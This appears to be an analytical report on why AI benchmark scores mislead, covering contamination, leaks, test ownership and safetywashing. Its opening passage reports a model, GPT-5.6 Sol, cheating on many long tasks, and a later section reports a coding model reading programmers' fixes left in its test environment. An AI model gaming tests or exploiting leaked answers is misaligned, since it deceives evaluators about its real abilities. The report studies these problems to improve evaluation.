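Each rule has a bias. Suppose a model tries ten long tasks, solves three honestly, fails three and cheats on four. Its success rate is 30% if cheating counts as failure, 70% if it counts as success and 50% if the cheating attempts are left out. The first rule may be too harsh, because the model might have solved some of the four tasks honestly if it had tried. The second gives the model credit for exploiting flaws in the test that may not exist in real work. In Sol's case, leaving the attempts out removed all the data for several of the most informative long tasks.

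The three results are so far apart because METR has few ways to check the model on long tasks. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn't measure it* describes a set of over 100 tasks that take people between a few minutes and a day. A horizon of 270 hours, or nearly seven working weeks, therefore extrapolates far beyond any task Sol attempted. The highest figure is 24 times the lowest, and the lowest would put Sol roughly level with the older Claude Opus 4.6.

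METR does not consider any of the three figures a robust measurement. It judged from the long-term trend and other benchmark scores OpenAI shared that Sol was not far ahead of the best existing models on software and research tasks, which makes the 270-hour figure hard to believe. METR also thinks the scaffold's prompts and the wording of the tasks can affect how often a model cheats, so a developer could change the model's time horizon by changing the instructions as well as the scoring rule.

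## Test questions in the training data

A developer can also raise a model's score through its training text. Contamination is the presence of test questions, answers or close copies in that text. Some contamination is hard to avoid because developers train language models on huge collections of web pages and code, and benchmark makers publish many of their questions online.

### Degrees of contamination

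Exact copies of test questions usually get into training data by accident. Someone posts a benchmark's questions and answers, a web crawler collects the page, and the developer's filter misses it. *LLM Benchmark Datasets Should Be Contamination-Resistant* (2026) notes that people quickly copy new benchmarks into code repositories, forums and other datasets, so removing the original file is not enough.

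Paraphrases and translations of test questions contain the same information in different words. They can also enter the training data by accident, or because a developer chooses a training set that someone built from a benchmark. *BAITBENCH* (2026) describes this second route.

Training data can contain the solutions to a benchmark even if it doesn't contain the test questions. SWE-bench tasks come from real repairs to open-source software, so a model's training data may include the repaired code or a discussion of the bug. Developers deliberately include such code because it teaches models to program.

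A developer might train a model on a test's format without using any of its questions, for example by training it on 100,000 other multiple-choice questions before a multiple-choice test. This isn't contamination, and it is normally deliberate, but it can change scores a great deal.

### How many points memorised questions add

Suppose a model has memorised a share m of the questions and would honestly solve a share p of any set of them. Its score is

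score = m + (1 − m) × p

If a model has memorised 20% of a test's questions and its true ability is 60%, it scores 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.6, or 68%. Memorising a fraction m of the questions inflates the score of a model with true ability p by m × (1 − p), which is 8 points here. The same amount of memorisation adds only 1 point for a model with a true ability of 95%, so contamination inflates scores most on tests that are still hard for models.

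The formula assumes that the memorised questions are of average difficulty. The inflation is zero if the model would have solved all of them anyway, while its score rises to 80% if it would have failed them all.

A model also doesn't memorise everything in its training data. *Proving Test Set Contamination in Black Box Language Models* (Oren, Meister and colleagues, 2023) cites earlier research in which a test set that appeared there once barely affected the score. The share of contaminated questions is therefore a poor estimate of m.

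A developer has little reason to search hard for test questions in its training data. If the developer in the example finds the memorised questions, it can retrain the model at great expense or report 60% while its rivals report whatever they got. If it doesn't look, it can honestly say that it knows of no problem. Oren and colleagues point out that developers' filters sometimes fail because of bugs or cover only a few benchmarks, and that competition had led some companies to release models without any contamination study. Some developers do look, including Meta, which reported contamination in its own Llama 2 models. *LLM Benchmark Datasets Should Be Contamination-Resistant* puts that contamination at over 16% of MMLU, a general-knowledge test.

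### Searching for shared text

The simplest check is to search the training data for the wording of the test. A program splits each question into short runs of words and looks for the same runs in the training text. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) suggests treating a question as suspicious if matching runs of eight words or word pieces cover more than 80% of it.

Some developers now also search for training tasks that are similar in meaning to test questions. *Scaling Agentic Data for Long-Horizon Terminal Intelligence* (2026) compared 1,535 training tasks with 3,251 test items from 12 groups of benchmarks, looking for exact matches, near-duplicates and tasks with similar content. The comparison left out the reference answers, so it could not catch a solution that had leaked without its question.

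Searching training data for the exact wording of test questions misses paraphrases and translations. It can also raise false alarms, for example when a reading test quotes a Wikipedia article that is in the training data independently of the test. Outsiders can seldom run such a search because most developers keep their training data secret.

### Testing for a preferred question order

Oren and colleagues devised a test that works without the training data. The questions in a benchmark file are usually in an arbitrary order. A model that never saw the file has no reason to find that order more likely than any other, but a model that trained on it may have learned which question follows which. The test works as follows:

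1. Join the questions in their published order and record the probability that the model assigns to the whole text.
2. Shuffle the questions and record the probability again, many times.
3. Check whether the published order is more probable than the shuffled ones.

Without contamination, the model would assign the published order a higher probability than all 99 shuffled versions only one time in 100. To get stronger evidence from fewer shuffles, the researchers split the file into blocks, shuffle the questions within each block, and test whether the published order gets a higher probability than the average shuffle across all the blocks.

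To check a method for detecting test sets in a model's training data, researchers deliberately added ten test sets to the training data of a small model. The method caught all seven sets that appeared at least 10 times and none of the three that appeared once. In further experiments, detection became reliable at about four copies.

The researchers then tested four public models, including Llama 2 and Mistral 7B, on eight benchmarks and found little evidence of widespread contamination. The clearest signal was for Mistral on a set of school science questions, with a p-value of 0.001. Across about 30 comparisons, a value that low would occur by chance about 3% of the time, and the researchers regard it as borderline. *MEGAVERSE* (2023), however, applied the method to small open models on multilingual benchmarks and flagged every model except one. The two studies used different benchmarks, so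 they may both be right. But the method can raise a false alarm when the published order isn't arbitrary, for instance because the questions are numbered.

The method detects only word-for-word copies in the original order, so shuffling the file before training would defeat it. It also needs the probabilities the model assigns to a text, which a developer may not provide. *Beyond the Black Box* (2026) reports that later training on human preferences erases the signals in these probabilities that such detectors rely on.

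Recent work has not solved these problems. *The Reliability Gap in Benchmark Auditing* (2026) tested existing detection methods on models that had gone through several stages of training, like commercial models. The methods succeeded in 201 of 335 trials, or 60%, which the paper describes as too unreliable for certifying that a benchmark is uncontaminated. The survey *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) concludes that no single method covers every type of contamination.

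### Writing a twin of the test

A more direct method is to write new questions of the same kind and see whether scores fall. Zhang, Da and colleagues (2024) at the data company Scale AI did this for GSM8K, a popular set of school maths problems from 2021, in *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic*. They paid people to write similar problems without help from a language model and kept 1,205 of them as a new set called GSM1k.

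A fair comparison needs two equally difficult sets, so the researchers matched the number of steps in the problems and the size of the answers. People asked to pick out one new problem from among four old ones succeeded 22% of the time, compared with 20% expected from guessing. In 15 minutes, people solved an average of 4.1 old problems or 4.4 new ones, so the new set was probably no harder.

Scores fell by as much as about 8% on the new problems. Microsoft's Phi models and most of Mistral's models did worse at almost every size, while the leading GPT, Claude and Gemini models showed little or no drop. Even the models with large drops had learned some arithmetic. Phi-2, for example, scored 6% lower but still solved more than half of the new problems.

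The leading models' results don't prove that their training data was clean, because a model that can solve nearly every problem gains almost nothing from memorising some of them, as the formula above predicts. Zhang and colleagues favour this explanation because Mistral's largest model showed no drop, and the company is unlikely to have cleaned the data for that model alone.

A drop isn't proof of contamination either. Models that assigned a higher probability to GSM8K's text tended to have larger drops, but the rank correlation was only 0.36. Some models had a few GSM8K problems in their training data and almost no drop, while one model with a large drop did not assign the text an especially high probability. Its developers may have trained it on reasoning steps taken from similar problems. A developer can also produce a drop by saving many versions of a model and releasing the one with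 the highest GSM8K score, because that score partly reflects luck on those particular questions.

### Using questions newer than the model

Instead of writing a second, matching test, evaluators can compare a model's scores on questions from before and after its training ended. If the model does much worse on the newer questions, it may have memorised the older ones. But the newer questions may also be harder. The next model may train on them too, so evaluators have to keep collecting more.

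GPT-6 Astra got a perfect score on ExploitBench, a hacking test that uses known software vulnerabilities. OpenAI acknowledged concerns that exposure to old vulnerabilities might have affected the results, so it checked the score with a second version built from 20 serious, recent browser vulnerabilities dating from June to August 2026.

| Test | GPT-6 Astra | GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|
| Original ExploitBench | 100% | 78.5% |
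| June–August 2026 version | 39.0% | 5.5% (11.5% with fewer limits) |

Astra's score fell by 61 points and Sol's by at least 67. Astra's drop is not a reliable measure of how much of its original score came from memory, because OpenAI describes no attempt to match the difficulty of the two sets, and some of the new tasks may be impossible. OpenAI's post also doesn't give the end date of Astra's training data, so readers can't be sure that all 20 vulnerabilities were new to the model.

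The check is better evidence about Astra's lead over Sol, which was still 27 points when Sol had fewer limits. Memory of old vulnerabilities therefore probably doesn't explain the whole improvement. With only 20 tasks, the standard error of Astra's 39% is about 11 points, so the size of the lead is uncertain. OpenAI also reports that Astra found and used two previously unknown vulnerabilities during the test, which it can't have read about. The 100% in OpenAI's opening paragraph is a poor guide to Astra's success rate on new vulnerabilities, but the improvement is probably real.

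### Memory and faulty tests in SWE-bench Verified

In 2024 OpenAI released SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 tasks that remained after engineers removed faulty ones from an older benchmark. OpenAI stopped reporting scores on it in February 2026. *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (OpenAI, 2026) gives two reasons. Models had memorised some of the tasks, which raises scores, and faulty tests rejected correct solutions, which lowers them.

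OpenAI first suspected memorisation when GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. In one, the hidden tests required a setting that the task description never mentioned. The model recalled in its written reasoning which version of the software had introduced that setting.

OpenAI then had GPT-5 question three models about every task: a chat version of GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash. GPT-5 had the answers and was allowed 15 turns to find a prompt that would draw out what the other model had memorized. A judge model rated how much task-specific detail each model revealed, and in the strongest cases another judge checked that GPT-5 had not given the answer away. For some tasks, all three models could reproduce the original fix or exact details of the description. Gemini did so for one task when given only the task's identification number.

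This is convincing evidence that each model had seen some of the material, but OpenAI published only examples and did not estimate how many tasks each model remembered or how many points this added. The 31 surprising successes are 6.2% of the benchmark, so if memory explained all of them, it would have added about 6 points to GPT-5.2's score. The true effect could be smaller if the model guessed some of the missing details, or larger if it remembered other tasks.

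To look for faulty tests, OpenAI examined 138 tasks that its o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each one. They found serious flaws in 59.4% of them:

- In 35.5%, the tests insisted on details such as a particular function name that the description never gave.
- In 18.8%, the tests checked for features that the description left out.
- The other 5.1% had miscellaneous faults.

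These 82 flawed tasks make up 16% of the benchmark, so a model with no prior knowledge of the tasks might not score much above 84%. The record at the time was 80.9%. The number of flawed tasks may be higher, because OpenAI audited only tasks that were difficult for o3, and tests that accept wrong solutions would mostly be among the tasks o3 passed.

The two problems also interact, because a model that has memorized the original fix can supply the function name that a faulty test requires. Suppose a model solves 80% of the 418 tasks with fair tests but none of the 82 flawed tasks, for a score of 67%. If it has memorized the fixes for 31 of the flawed tasks, its score rises to 73%. Memorization inflates the score by 6 points, but it still understates the model's 80% success rate on tasks with fair tests.

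### The audit of SWE-Bench Pro

In February, OpenAI recommended SWE-Bench Pro as a replacement. OpenAI's questioning method had found fewer and milder cases of memorisation there, and no model could reproduce a complete fix. In July, OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* withdrew the recommendation because it estimated that about 30% of the tasks were broken.

An automated filter flagged 286 of the 731 public tasks. AI agents investigated these, and a researcher who reviewed their findings judged 200 tasks (27.4% of the 731) to be broken. Five software engineers also reviewed each flagged task, and the engineers judged 249 (34.1%) to be broken.

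Many of the faults were again overly strict tests or vague descriptions, which lower scores, but some tests let incomplete solutions pass, which raises scores. Engineers named these lax tests as the main fault in 9.4% of all tasks, and the agents' review found them in 4.1%.

OpenAI also reports that the best models' pass rate rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. If 30% of the tasks were impossible, no model could score above 70%, so the best model must have passed broken tasks worth at least 10 points, through lenient tests, good guesses or memory. The audit doesn't separate these causes, so it doesn't show whether the 80.3% is too high or too low.

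The audit gives OpenAI a good reason for leaving SWE-Bench Pro out of Astra's launch table, even though a rival had led on it in July. But a developer has more reason to look for faults in a test when a rival is ahead on it. To its credit, OpenAI also checked ExploitBench, on which Astra had a perfect score.

### IQuest-Coder and answers left in the test environment

Answers can also leak during the test itself. IQuest-Coder is a family of open coding models from the research division of Ubiquant, a Beijing hedge fund, according to Clauday's *IQuest-Coder-V1*. SWE-bench Verified gives a model a copy of a software project from before human programmers fixed a problem. In IQuest-Coder's runs, the copy still contained the project's later version history, including the programmers' fixes, and the model read solutions there.

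The benchmark's maintainers described this as a bug in their own software and fixed it. Product Hunt's *IQuest Coder* lists the model's score as 76.2%, but readers can't tell from the score alone how many points, if any, came from copied solutions. The developer may not have intended any of this, although it could have noticed the problem by reading records of the model's actions.

Checks on training data wouldn't catch this kind of leak in the test environment, because the model could have trained on clean data. Rerunning the test in the same faulty environment wouldn't catch it either. Epoch AI prevents it by deleting all version history after the original bug report and blocking internet access.

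### Practice on the test task

Even without a leak, a developer can raise a score by training its model on the type of task a benchmark contains. *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence* (Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt, 2024) argues that such training explains much of the apparent difference between models, but does not treat it as misconduct.

They tested 56 models on MMLU and on GSM8K. All were base models, meaning that their developers had not yet tuned them to follow instructions. The researchers compared models from before and after November 2023, about when developers' reports began to mention practices such as adding instructions and answers to the main training data. To allow for differences in computing power, they fitted the formula

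score = α × max(0, log C − c) + θN + r

Here C is the computing power used in training, c is the level at which models start to beat guessing, and r is the score from guessing. N is 1 for newer models and 0 for older ones, so θ is the newer models' advantage at equal computing power. This advantage was 7 points on MMLU and 19 on GSM8K.

The researchers then trained every model on the same extra data, using about 100,000 multiple-choice questions from other tests for MMLU and about 600,000 maths problems for GSM8K. The older models improved much more than the newer ones, and θ became too small to distinguish from zero. The average model also moved 4.8 places in the MMLU rankings and 7.7 places in the GSM8K rankings, where one model moved 21 places.

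Another experiment changed only the format. The usual method for two other tests, ARC and HellaSwag, is to check which answer the model rates as the most likely continuation of the question. Newer models had no significant advantage in this format, but they had a large one when the researchers listed the same answers as options A to D, as in MMLU. Their advantage on MMLU disappeared when the researchers put it into the continuation format. Memorised MMLU questions can't explain the results on ARC and HellaSwag, so the newer models had probably become better at answering multiple-choice questions without gaining knowledge.

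The evidence is weaker for GSM8K. Training on 600,000 maths problems teaches a model mathematics as well as the style of the test, so the extra training may have given older models a skill that newer ones already had. In that case, the original 19-point gap was a real difference in ability. The format experiment avoids this objection for MMLU, but the researchers had no equivalent for GSM8K.

A developer could also reply that practice makes a better product, since users want models that answer questions and solve maths problems. This is a good defence when the skill carries over to users' own work, but few users need help with multiple-choice questions. Under this report's definition, a higher MMLU score from practice is not inflated, because the released model would earn it on new questions in the same format, but it misleads people who read it as a measure of knowledge. A twin such as GSM1k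 would not reveal the problem, because practice on the format helps equally with the old and new questions.

Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues think banning practice would be futile. They compare it to the altitude training that helped some runners at the 1968 Olympics in Mexico City. The organisers did not prohibit it, and other athletes then took it up. The researchers propose giving every model the same practice before testing it. This requires suitable training data and considerable computing power, and outsiders can do it only if the developer lets them train the model further. The researchers found similar results for 36 models already tuned for instructions or chat. However, the largest models in the study had 70 billion parameters, and it is unknown whether practice explains as much of the difference between today's leading commercial models.

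## Developers who fund, own or see the test in advance

A developer that paid for a test or wrote it can see the questions without a leak. OpenAI paid for FrontierMath, a set of research-level mathematics problems, owned the problems and could read most of the solutions. Google launched Humanity's First Exam in November 2026. It paid for the test, owns it, can read it and employs the people who wrote it. Each of these ties can raise a developer's score even if the developer never trains a model on the questions.

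### How each tie can raise a score

A company that pays for a test can influence its subject, difficulty and publication date. It has a reason to fund tests in fields where it expects its next model to do well, and to have them published shortly before that model's release. The test's maker may also hope for another commission. If readers know who paid, they can look for these effects, but they still can't see which tests the company declined to fund.

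A developer that owns a test decides who else can see the questions. It can run the test on its own models as often as it likes and wait for a good result before publishing, while rivals may get only a final score from whoever runs the test. Disclosing the ownership alerts readers to this advantage but doesn't remove it.

Seeing the questions in advance helps a developer most directly. For example, FrontierMath requires a model to submit its answer as a Python function that takes no inputs and runs in at most 30 seconds, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*. A developer that knows this can train its model to write such functions for other problems and buy practice problems on the most common topics. It can also run the test on many snapshots of a model and release the one with the highest score, which may be partly luck. Epoch now publishes the format and some sample questions,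 which lets every developer practise on the format but doesn't let rivals test their snapshots on the private problems.

Benchmark authors who work for a developer choose the questions, the scoring rule and the models used to try the questions out. They may favour tasks that their company has worked on, even unintentionally, and their colleagues can learn from them what the test rewards without opening the test file. Readers know about this tie because a paper normally lists its authors' employers, but they don't know which questions the authors discarded.

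### The FrontierMath agreement

Epoch AI announced FrontierMath in November 2024. According to Fortune (2025), the benchmark contained only new, unpublished problems, so they could not have been in models' training data, and leading models solved less than 2% of them.

Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark* later described how the test was funded and who controlled it. The investor Nat Friedman had paid for a pilot. Epoch then approached several possible funders and chose OpenAI, which supplied money and technical expertise and commissioned 300 problems. OpenAI owned these problems and had access to the questions and solutions, except for a planned held-out set. Epoch could test any company's models and publish the results, but it needed OpenAI's written permission to share the problems with anyone else.

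Epoch also needed permission to disclose OpenAI's involvement. It says it asked before the November announcement and received permission shortly before OpenAI presented its o3 model on 20 December. The FrontierMath paper first mentioned OpenAI's support in its fifth version, which Epoch posted on the day of the presentation. Epoch still did not explain that OpenAI owned the problems and could see them.

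More than 60 mathematicians helped write the FrontierMath problems, The Decoder reports. In January 2025 a contractor complained in a post on the forum LessWrong, *FrontierMath was funded by OpenAI*, that many of the mathematicians had not known who was paying. Epoch had told them to keep the problems out of email and shared online editors, which suggested that nobody outside Epoch would see the problems.

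Tamay Besiroglu, Epoch's associate director, apologised in a reply to the post. He wrote that the contract had prevented Epoch from disclosing the source of the funding or OpenAI's access to the data. Epoch had told some mathematicians that an AI company was involved, but not systematically and without naming it. In a later statement, Epoch added that the contract allowed it to tell contributors that an AI company was the sponsor, so the contract does not explain why many of them heard nothing about a sponsor.

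Besiroglu also said that Epoch had a verbal agreement with OpenAI not to use the problems for training. One contributor replied that even a written promise would not be very reassuring, because outsiders could hardly check it and developers often fail to notice what is in their training data. Others objected that even without training on the problems, OpenAI could still use the scores to decide which changes to its models were working.

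OpenAI's Nat McAleese answered both concerns in public comments collected by the forum user bruce. He said that OpenAI had not used FrontierMath to guide the development of o1 or o3 "at all", had downloaded the problems long after fixing the training data, and had looked at o3's results only after choosing the version to announce. If this is accurate, OpenAI neither trained o3 on the problems nor used them to choose a version. The timing makes his account plausible, since one forum commenter put the start of work on the problems at around September 2024, three months before the announcement. But McAleese worked for the company whose score was in question, and his account covers only those two models.

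The best safeguard, a held-out set, did not exist yet. Besiroglu's reply read as if it did, but Epoch's lead mathematician, Elliot Glazer, wrote that Epoch was still building it. Glazer personally believed o3's score was legitimate, but said that Epoch could not vouch for the score until it had run its own test.

Epoch planned a held-out set of 50 problems for which OpenAI would receive the questions but not the solutions. This would stop a model from memorising Epoch's solutions, but OpenAI could still study the topics or pay mathematicians to solve the problems. The set is also small. If a model's true success rate were 25% on both the 50 held-out problems and the other 250, the standard error of the difference between its scores would be 6.7 points, so the gap would have to exceed 13 points to be statistically significant.

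### Why o3 scored 25% and then 10%

OpenAI announced a score of 25.2% for o3, when the previous best was 2%. Epoch's own result for the public version of o3, released on 18 April 2025, was about 10% (Crouse, 2025, *OpenAI's o3*).

The 15-point gap is too large to be due to chance. If OpenAI used 180 problems and Epoch 290, as Epoch thought possible, the gap is about four standard errors. The proposed explanations are differences in the scaffold, computing budget, set of problems and model version.

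Epoch suggested that OpenAI might have got its higher score by using a more powerful internal scaffold or letting the model compute for longer. OpenAI's December results had also included a lower score that matched the one Epoch later found, according to a TechCrunch article that BusinessGhana reprinted, but OpenAI promoted the higher one.

The change in problems could explain part of the gap. A score of 25.2% on 180 problems is 45 correct answers. If Epoch's 290 problems included those 45 and o3 failed all the others, it would still score 15.5%. So the larger set could explain at most about 10 of the 15 points, unless Epoch had removed some of the problems that o3 solved.

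The version of the model probably mattered too. ARC Prize's *Analyzing o3 and o4-mini with ARC-AGI* (2025) reports OpenAI's confirmation that the o3 it released was a different model from the December preview and had less computing power available. On the puzzle benchmark ARC-AGI-1, which OpenAI doesn't own, the preview scored 76% with a low computing budget and 88% with a high one. The released o3 scored 41% at low reasoning effort and 53% at medium. Part of that drop may be due to training, because OpenAI had trained the preview on 75% of the ARC-AGI-1 dataset but did not train the released model on it directly. Wenda Zhou, a member of OpenAI's technical staff, publicly gave a similar explanation for FrontierMath, and Candid.Technology quotes him as saying that the company had made the released model cheaper to run and more useful in general.

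The gap does not prove that OpenAI misused its access, because the differences in set-up, problems and model could also have produced it. Epoch's rerun was also a poor test for misuse, because OpenAI could see most of the problems in it. If OpenAI had trained both versions of o3 on those problems, both scores would have been too high. A better test would compare o3's score on them with its score on problems whose solutions OpenAI had never seen.

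OpenAI's smaller o3-mini showed a similar gap. *Don’t over-update on FrontierMath results* quotes OpenAI's claim that the model solved over 32% of the problems with a Python tool, while it solved 11% with Epoch's scaffold. OpenAI reported nearly the same success rate on the hardest tier (over 28%) as on the whole set, but Epoch found that o3-mini did much better on the easiest tier than on the other two. Memorised answers could produce OpenAI's flatter pattern, since a model can recall the answer to a hard problem as easily as the answer to an easy one. Better tools or more computing could also produce it, and Epoch compared the tiers at a lower reasoning setting than OpenAI used for its figure. Epoch gave the same explanations as for o3 and added that it did not fully know OpenAI's methods.

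The 25.2% score reported for o3 is inflated by about 15 points if Epoch's set-up fairly represented ordinary use, and by less if Epoch's scaffold limited the model's performance.

### FrontierMath since the dispute

Epoch promised in its statement to tell contributors about industry funding and data access before they start work, and to publish the same information about each benchmark. By November 2026 its FrontierMath pages stated that OpenAI had funded the test and had "exclusive access to a subset of the benchmark". Epoch now discloses the arrangement, but OpenAI still has access its rivals lack. Under the terms Epoch published, OpenAI owns the 300 original problems, including those with withheld solutions. OpenAI also commissioned the harder problems that Epoch later added as Tier 4. Epoch AI's *Funders* page lists its large donors, and the biggest recent gift is $22.7 million from Coefficient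 Giving in October 2026.

In June 2026 Epoch AI released a corrected edition of FrontierMath, described in *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)*, after finding errors in 42% of the problems. It corrected 135 problems and removed 12, leaving 295 in the main set and 43 in Tier 4. Scores from the two editions are therefore not directly comparable, and o3's scores of 25% and 10% both come from the uncorrected edition.

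The errors in Epoch's official answers offer a possible check for memorisation. A model that gave the same wrong answer might have seen it, though it might also have made the same mistake as a human mathematician. A pattern of such matches in OpenAI's models but not in others would be hard to explain without memorisation.

Two of the Tier 4 problems are public, so models take the test on the remaining 41. GPT-6 Astra's 97.6% is 40 correct answers, and the 87.8% that OpenAI's table gave for Claude Fable 5.1 is 36. Anthropic doesn't have OpenAI's access, so a strong model can evidently solve most of these problems without it. The lead is also only four problems. Even if Astra solved everything that Fable solved and four more, the gap could be due to chance. When two equally good models disagree on four problems, one of them will solve all four one time in eight.

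Epoch AI's *About FrontierMath* also describes a set of open problems that mathematicians have seriously tried and failed to solve, with answers that a computer can check. A sponsor can't get the solutions in advance because nobody has them, but a developer that knows the problems can still focus on them.

### Tests that developers write themselves

Google DeepMind's *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) measures whether models get easy questions right every time. All nine authors work for Google. The test has 544 questions in 136 families of four similar questions, such as counting the mugs in a picture that have no steam rising from them. To pass a family, a model must answer all four questions correctly in repeated attempts.

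The scoring rule determines whether the test separates the best models. If one success in four attempts is enough, the top five models all pass 100% of the families. Under a stricter rule, they pass between 80.5% and 92.4%. Google chose the stricter rule, but *An AI reliability test scored one chatbot at over 92 percent* (Rojas, 2026) reports that its Gemini 4 Neon came third, behind OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra in first place and GPT-6.2 Sol in second.

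This is good evidence that Google did not rig the test to put its own model on top, but it doesn't make the ranking neutral. The researchers kept a starting question only if at least one of five models got it wrong at least once in four attempts. Suppose each of the five fails one candidate question in ten, independently of the others. The researchers would then keep 41% of the candidates, and each of the five models would fail 24% of those, while an equally good model outside the group would still fail only 10%. The five actual models were two from Gemini, two from Claude and one from OpenAI. Newer models probably share some weaknesses with their predecessors, so the filter may have lowered Google's and Anthropic's scores more than OpenAI's.

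Rojas (2026) reports in *Google DeepMind launches Humanity's First Exam to test AI reliability* that Google also keeps 432 of the 544 questions private. This keeps rivals from tuning their models to those questions, but it does not stop Google, whose staff wrote them. Google's third place in the first ranking does not show how it will use the questions when it develops its next model. An outside body could check for such tuning by writing new families of questions that Google has not seen.

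The eight internal tests in OpenAI's Astra launch table are harder to trust, since Astra ranked first on all of them and outsiders can't easily verify the results. Even a reported loss on a company's own test is less reassuring if the company publishes only some of its tests, because readers never see the ones it shelved after a bad result.

A developer can also have a weaker tie to a test, by investing in a company that helped make it. The data company Scale AI made Humanity's Last Exam with the non-profit Center for AI Safety, and Meta bought a large stake in Scale in 2025. The stake does not prove that Meta saw or used Scale's test data, so any claim that it gave Meta an unfair advantage on the exam is an allegation. The exam's main questions are public, but Scale AI's *Humanity's Last Exam (Preview)* also describes a private set for detecting models overfitted to them. If rivals' scores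 fell on the private questions and a Meta model's did not, that would be a reason to investigate, though the score of a model never tuned to the public questions would not fall either.

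## Safety benchmarks that mostly measure capability

A safety score can mislead readers even when the test's owner has no stake in the result and the developer reports it correctly. Safetywashing means presenting a gain in general capability as a gain in safety. *Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart and colleagues, 2024) examined how many safety benchmarks allow this.

Suppose a developer trains a larger model and tests its truthfulness with questions that people often get wrong. The old model answered 50% correctly, and the new one answers 65% correctly because it knows more facts. The developer did no work on honesty, but it announces that its new model is 15 points more truthful. The score isn't inflated, since anyone who reran the test on the released model would get the same result. But readers will probably mistake the gain from a larger model for progress on a safety problem.

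Ren and colleagues give the example of BBQ, a test of social bias. Half of its questions are ambiguous, meaning that the text doesn't show which of two people did something, so a model that names one of them is guessing or relying on a stereotype. The other half are "disambiguated" by including the answer in the text, so the model mainly has to read carefully. BBQ's makers included this half as a comparison, but Google DeepMind reported scores on it as a safety result for its Gemma models. Ren and colleagues write that developers often make this mistake, but they name only this case. Their study is therefore better evidence that developers could safetywash than that they regularly do.

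Safetywashing can be unintentional. Companies want to look responsible, especially when regulators are watching, and researchers can win grants by describing their work as safety research. Ren and colleagues add that people tend to treat anything a safety team publishes as safety work.

### Measuring how closely a test tracks capability

Ren and colleagues compared safety scores with a single capability score for each model:

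1. They collected the scores of 26 chat models on 12 capability tests, including MMLU (general knowledge) and GSM8K (school maths), in a table with one row per model and one column per test.
2. They standardised each column to a mean of 0 and a variance of 1, so that a test with widely spread scores would not dominate.
3. They combined the columns using principal component analysis, which finds the weighted sum of the tests that varies most from model to model. If Bᵢⱼ is model i's standardised score on test j and wⱼ is the test's weight, then the capability score of model i is Σⱼ wⱼBᵢⱼ.
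4. They ranked the models by capability score and by safety score, with higher always meaning safer, and calculated the correlation between the two rankings.

The last step uses Spearman's rank correlation. If d is the difference between a model's two ranks and n is the number of models, then without ties

ρ = 1 − 6Σd² / (n(n² − 1))

The correlation is 100% if the two rankings are the same, about zero if they are unrelated, and −100% if one is the reverse of the other. Suppose five models have capability ranks 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 and safety ranks 2, 1, 3, 5, 4. The two ranks differ by one place for four of the models, so Σd² is 4 and the correlation is 1 − 24/120, or 80%.

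The combined score accounted for 70.8% of the variance in the 12 tests, so one number summarizes these models' general ability reasonably well. *The Bitter Lesson for AI Safety Research* (adamk, Ren and colleagues, 2024) presented the study on LessWrong, where a reader asked why they had not simply averaged the tests. The co-author adamk replied that their method gives more weight to tests that separate the models better, and that an average would probably produce very similar results.

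Ren and colleagues also correlated safety scores with the computing power used to train each model, which they knew or could estimate for 21 of the 26 models. This check does not depend on the choice of capability tests, and it produced nearly the same correlations for most of the benchmarks that correlated strongly with capability. Scores on ETHICS, a test of moral knowledge, had a correlation of 82.2% with capability and 81.6% with computing power.

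### Results for models from 2024

| Test | What it measures | Correlation with capability | Approximate 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| ETHICS | Recognising everyday moral norms | 82.2% | 63% to 92% |
| TruthfulQA (multiple choice) | Avoiding common misconceptions | 81.2% | 61% to 91% |
| MT-Bench | Quality of conversation, as a language model rates it | 78.7% | 57% to 90% |
| GPQA | Difficult science questions | 77.7% | 55% to 90% |
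| BBQ, disambiguated | Questions whose answer is in the text | 76.8% | 53% to 89% |
| Chatbot Arena | Visitors' votes for the better answer | 62.1% | 30% to 82% |
| CrowS-Pairs | Stereotypes | 28.5% | −13% to 61% |
| Human-written jailbreaks | Resisting prompts meant to defeat safeguards | −31.4% | −63% to 10% |
| BBQ, ambiguous | Questions whose answer is not in the text | −37.3% | −67% to 3% |
| MACHIAVELLI | Avoiding harmful conduct in text games | −49.9% | −75% to −13% |
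| Sycophancy | Not repeating the user's preferred answer | −66.8% | −84% to −37% |
| WMDP, biosecurity | Lacking knowledge useful for weapons | −87.5% | −94% to −73% |

The intervals assume that the 26 models are independent of one another.

Ren and colleagues call a correlation below 40% low and, as an example of a high one, give the 67.5% average between pairs of capability tests. But the figures in the table are correlations with the combined score, which is less noisy than any single test. A fairer comparison is the average correlation between the 12 capability tests and that combined score, which is 83%, partly because each test is itself part of the score. By this standard, ETHICS and TruthfulQA look like capability tests, while Chatbot Arena tracks the combined score about as closely as the lowest of the 12, a set of competition maths problems at 61.5%.

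The paper concludes that around half of safety benchmarks are closely tied to capability, but this share depends on what counts as a safety benchmark. The paper includes GPQA because its makers hoped researchers would use it to study how people can supervise models that know more than they do. Developers such as OpenAI report GPQA as a test of scientific ability, so few readers would mistake a high score for a safety result. The paper also includes Chatbot Arena as a test of alignment with human preferences, yet *PropensityBench* (2025), a test of models' tendency towards dangerous behaviour, uses Arena ratings to measure general capability.

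WMDP tracks capability more closely than ETHICS does, but in the opposite direction, because it tests knowledge and wrong answers raise the safety score. A developer therefore can't use it to present a larger model as safer, but a weak model could look safe because it knows very little.

Dan Hendrycks, who had the idea for the study and decided how to present it, also helped create several of the tests in the table, including WMDP, MACHIAVELLI and ETHICS. The paper treats the first two favourably but not the third, so his involvement doesn't seem to have produced a consistent bias.

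### Calibration and the Brier score

Ren and colleagues' clearest example of safetywashing concerns calibration, the match between a model's confidence and its accuracy. When a well-calibrated model is 70% sure of its answers, 70% of them are right. Calibration matters for safety because users need to know when to distrust an answer.

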